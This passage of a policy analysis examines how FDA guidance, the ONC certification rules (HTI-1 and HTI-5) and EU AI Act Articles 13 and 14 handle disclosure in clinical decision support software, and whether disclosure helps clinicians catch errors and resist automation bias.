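Software can lose the exemption through poor disclosure alone. In one example, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram report. FDA would treat it as a device because clinicians can't tell which entries in the record it uses, how independent the training and test data were, or which variables influenced the recommendation. In another, software ranks depression treatments using published studies. It identifies the patient data it uses, but clinicians can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. FDA classifies both as devices without considering how often clinicians would accept wrong advice.

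### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

FDA interprets the third criterion to exclude software that gives a specific treatment or diagnosis instead of options. A dose of 2.5 mg looks like a specific treatment. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include software that recommends one antibiotic or gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The apixaban software would probably fall under this policy, because the label gives one dose for any set of values, whether or not those values are current.

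Experiments give only mixed support to FDA's general preference for options. Adam and colleagues' results are a reason to avoid directives, but the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when shown a list of diagnoses than when shown a single one.

FDA considers that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. FDA previously placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the move leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged. The 6 January version of the guidance still contained some of the old wording, as the National Law Review noted, but FDA removed it in a correction on 29 January.

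Covington also points out that FDA does not define "time-critical", and FDA's examples leave the boundary unclear. FDA would regulate software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, but it also treats predicting hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical without giving a time window. GutGPT would be hard to classify because it predicts outcomes over 30 days for a patient who is bleeding now.

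FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, in the same part of the guidance. It argues that the bias increases in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. It therefore considers both time pressure and the software's level of automation when it applies the fourth criterion. The only source it cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision support.

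### Source attributes in US health records

Separate US rules apply to decision support supplied with electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for this software. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified product, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

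A rule called HTI-1 required certified products to provide "source attributes" by the end of 2024. These attributes describe the decision support tool rather than the origin of a particular statement, so they are not source attribution, despite the similar name.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) distinguishes between evidence-based and predictive tools. DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes Significant Changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers models that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition applies regardless of risk, so it seems to cover both a bleeding-risk model and an LLM that recommends a dose. The apixaban rule presumably counts as evidence-based.

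| Kind of tool | Examples of required source attributes |
|---|---|
| Evidence-based | Citation, developer, funding source, release and revision dates, use of certain demographic and social data |
| Predictive | Intended use, uses outside its scope, known risks, training data, external validation |

Users had to be able to read this information in plain language. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a product could display it directly, let users click through to it, or link to it elsewhere. A clinician might therefore see none of it beside the recommendation.

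These requirements end on 28 December 2026. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing them, and Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The proposal, which covered many other certification rules, drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support rules unchanged.

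ONC dropped many of its other proposals but finalized this one on 28 October 2026. The final rule removes the requirement for source attributes for both kinds of tool, and the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that ONC based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers may still provide it voluntarily, but hospitals that want to be sure of getting it will need to put it in their contracts.

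### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer (the "provider") of a high-risk system, including an AI-enabled medical device, to supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists the required contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the training data. The instructions are for the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system under its authority. In a hospital, this would usually be the hospital, not each clinician.

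Article 13 also requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain that output. The article does not require a display to link each statement to its source.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

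Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors in an LLM's recommendations misled physicians who had AI training. It's also unclear who should do more about the bias, since a hospital often can't redesign a vendor's display and the vendor can't give clinicians more time to read it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers.

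Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start date for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that emergency patient triage systems are on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the requirements begin on 2 December 2027.

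The requirements for medical devices could become narrower before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit them because existing product law already gives equivalent protection. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains a separate Commission proposal to move medical devices into a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply by default. The Omnibus did not make that change. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry body, had argued for applying the requirements through medical device law alone, and said it was disappointed when legislators agreed to keep devices in the high-risk regime.

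### Information about the system and information about the patient

Most of the information these rules cover is the same for every patient. Suppose two 81-year-old women each have a recorded weight of 58 kg, but only one still weighs that. A page on the software's purpose, training data and accuracy would be identical for both, so it can't show which woman would get the wrong dose. The date each weight was recorded could at least show the clinician which value to check.

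| Rule | About the system in general | About one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Purpose, inputs, development and testing | Patient data used, how the software applied its logic to them, and known gaps |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Citation and developer, or training data and validation | None of the attributes listed above |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Purpose, accuracy, risks and limitations | Help in interpreting or explaining the output, without specified fields |

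General information can still affect how much a clinician should rely on a particular recommendation. In the cost account, it helps her estimate p, the chance that advice from this system is wrong. She can refine the estimate if she knows that the training data contained nobody like her patient. But she has to find that fact, connect it with the patient and give it enough weight. In scenario K of the myeloma experiment, the software found the fact and connected it with the patient, but the warning changed almost no physician's choice.

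Showing a clinician the sources of a particular recommendation helps her find an error in it, which general information rarely does. FDA comes closest to asking for this, but it does not ask for a link from every generated sentence to a dated entry in the patient's record. Software could meet FDA's recommendations for a dosing rule and still show an unsourced paragraph from an LLM beside it.

### Whether a visible basis leads to independent review

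Disclosure protects a patient only if the clinician reads it, understands it, recognises that something is wrong and changes her decision. The experiments and usage data showed problems at each stage. Doctors in the stroke-prevention trial left most notifications unopened, most physicians in the myeloma experiment could not describe a validation check they had seen, and physicians using CORA often misjudged the passages it cited.

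The basis may also be too closely tied to the recommendation to allow an independent review. In the apixaban case, the evidence of the error comes from the scales, which are not part of the basis the software can show.

These studies show that giving clinicians the means to review a recommendation doesn't reliably lead them to review it or to catch its errors. This matters most for exempt software, because the law leaves the clinician to do some of the checking that FDA might otherwise have done. However, none of the studies compared software that followed FDA's recommendations with software that hid its basis, so clinicians might do even worse without disclosure.

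A stricter usability test could address part of this problem. Developers could use the planned display to show clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations, including some based on outdated values, and measure RAIR and RSR.

### Disclosure for purchasers and investigators

A defender of disclosure could reply that it has readers other than bedside clinicians. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that source attributes were also meant to help organisations judge whether predictive tools were fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. For example, a hospital pharmacist who read that a bleeding-risk model had never been tested on people over 80 could stop the hospital from using it for thousands of patients that age. The disclosure would then be worthwhile even if no other clinician there read it.

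This is a good objection to ONC's argument based on low engagement, because a few informed readers may be enough when they choose software for everyone else. ONC would also need to know whether purchasers and safety committees used the information. Without the rule, large hospitals could demand the information in their contracts, but small practices may have less power to do so. Commenters on the proposal warned that providers would have to verify software's capabilities themselves, and that developers could charge extra for features that were no longer required. FDA's guidance still gives developers who want the exemption a reason to disclose much of the same information.

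But the reply supports disclosure to institutions, not the assumption that clinicians will review each recommendation. Even a careful purchaser who rejects badly tested models can't know in advance that one patient's weight will be out of date.

Accountability after an error depends more on provenance. To find out why the patient received half the recommended dose of apixaban, an investigator would need the patient's weight as used by the software, the date of that weight, the version of the rule and what the clinician saw. The bleeding score's validation results would not explain the dose. Provenance information could also shift blame onto the clinician, since a vendor could argue that the date was on the screen. The investigator would then need to know whether the display made the date easy to notice or put it behind a link that clinicians rarely opened.
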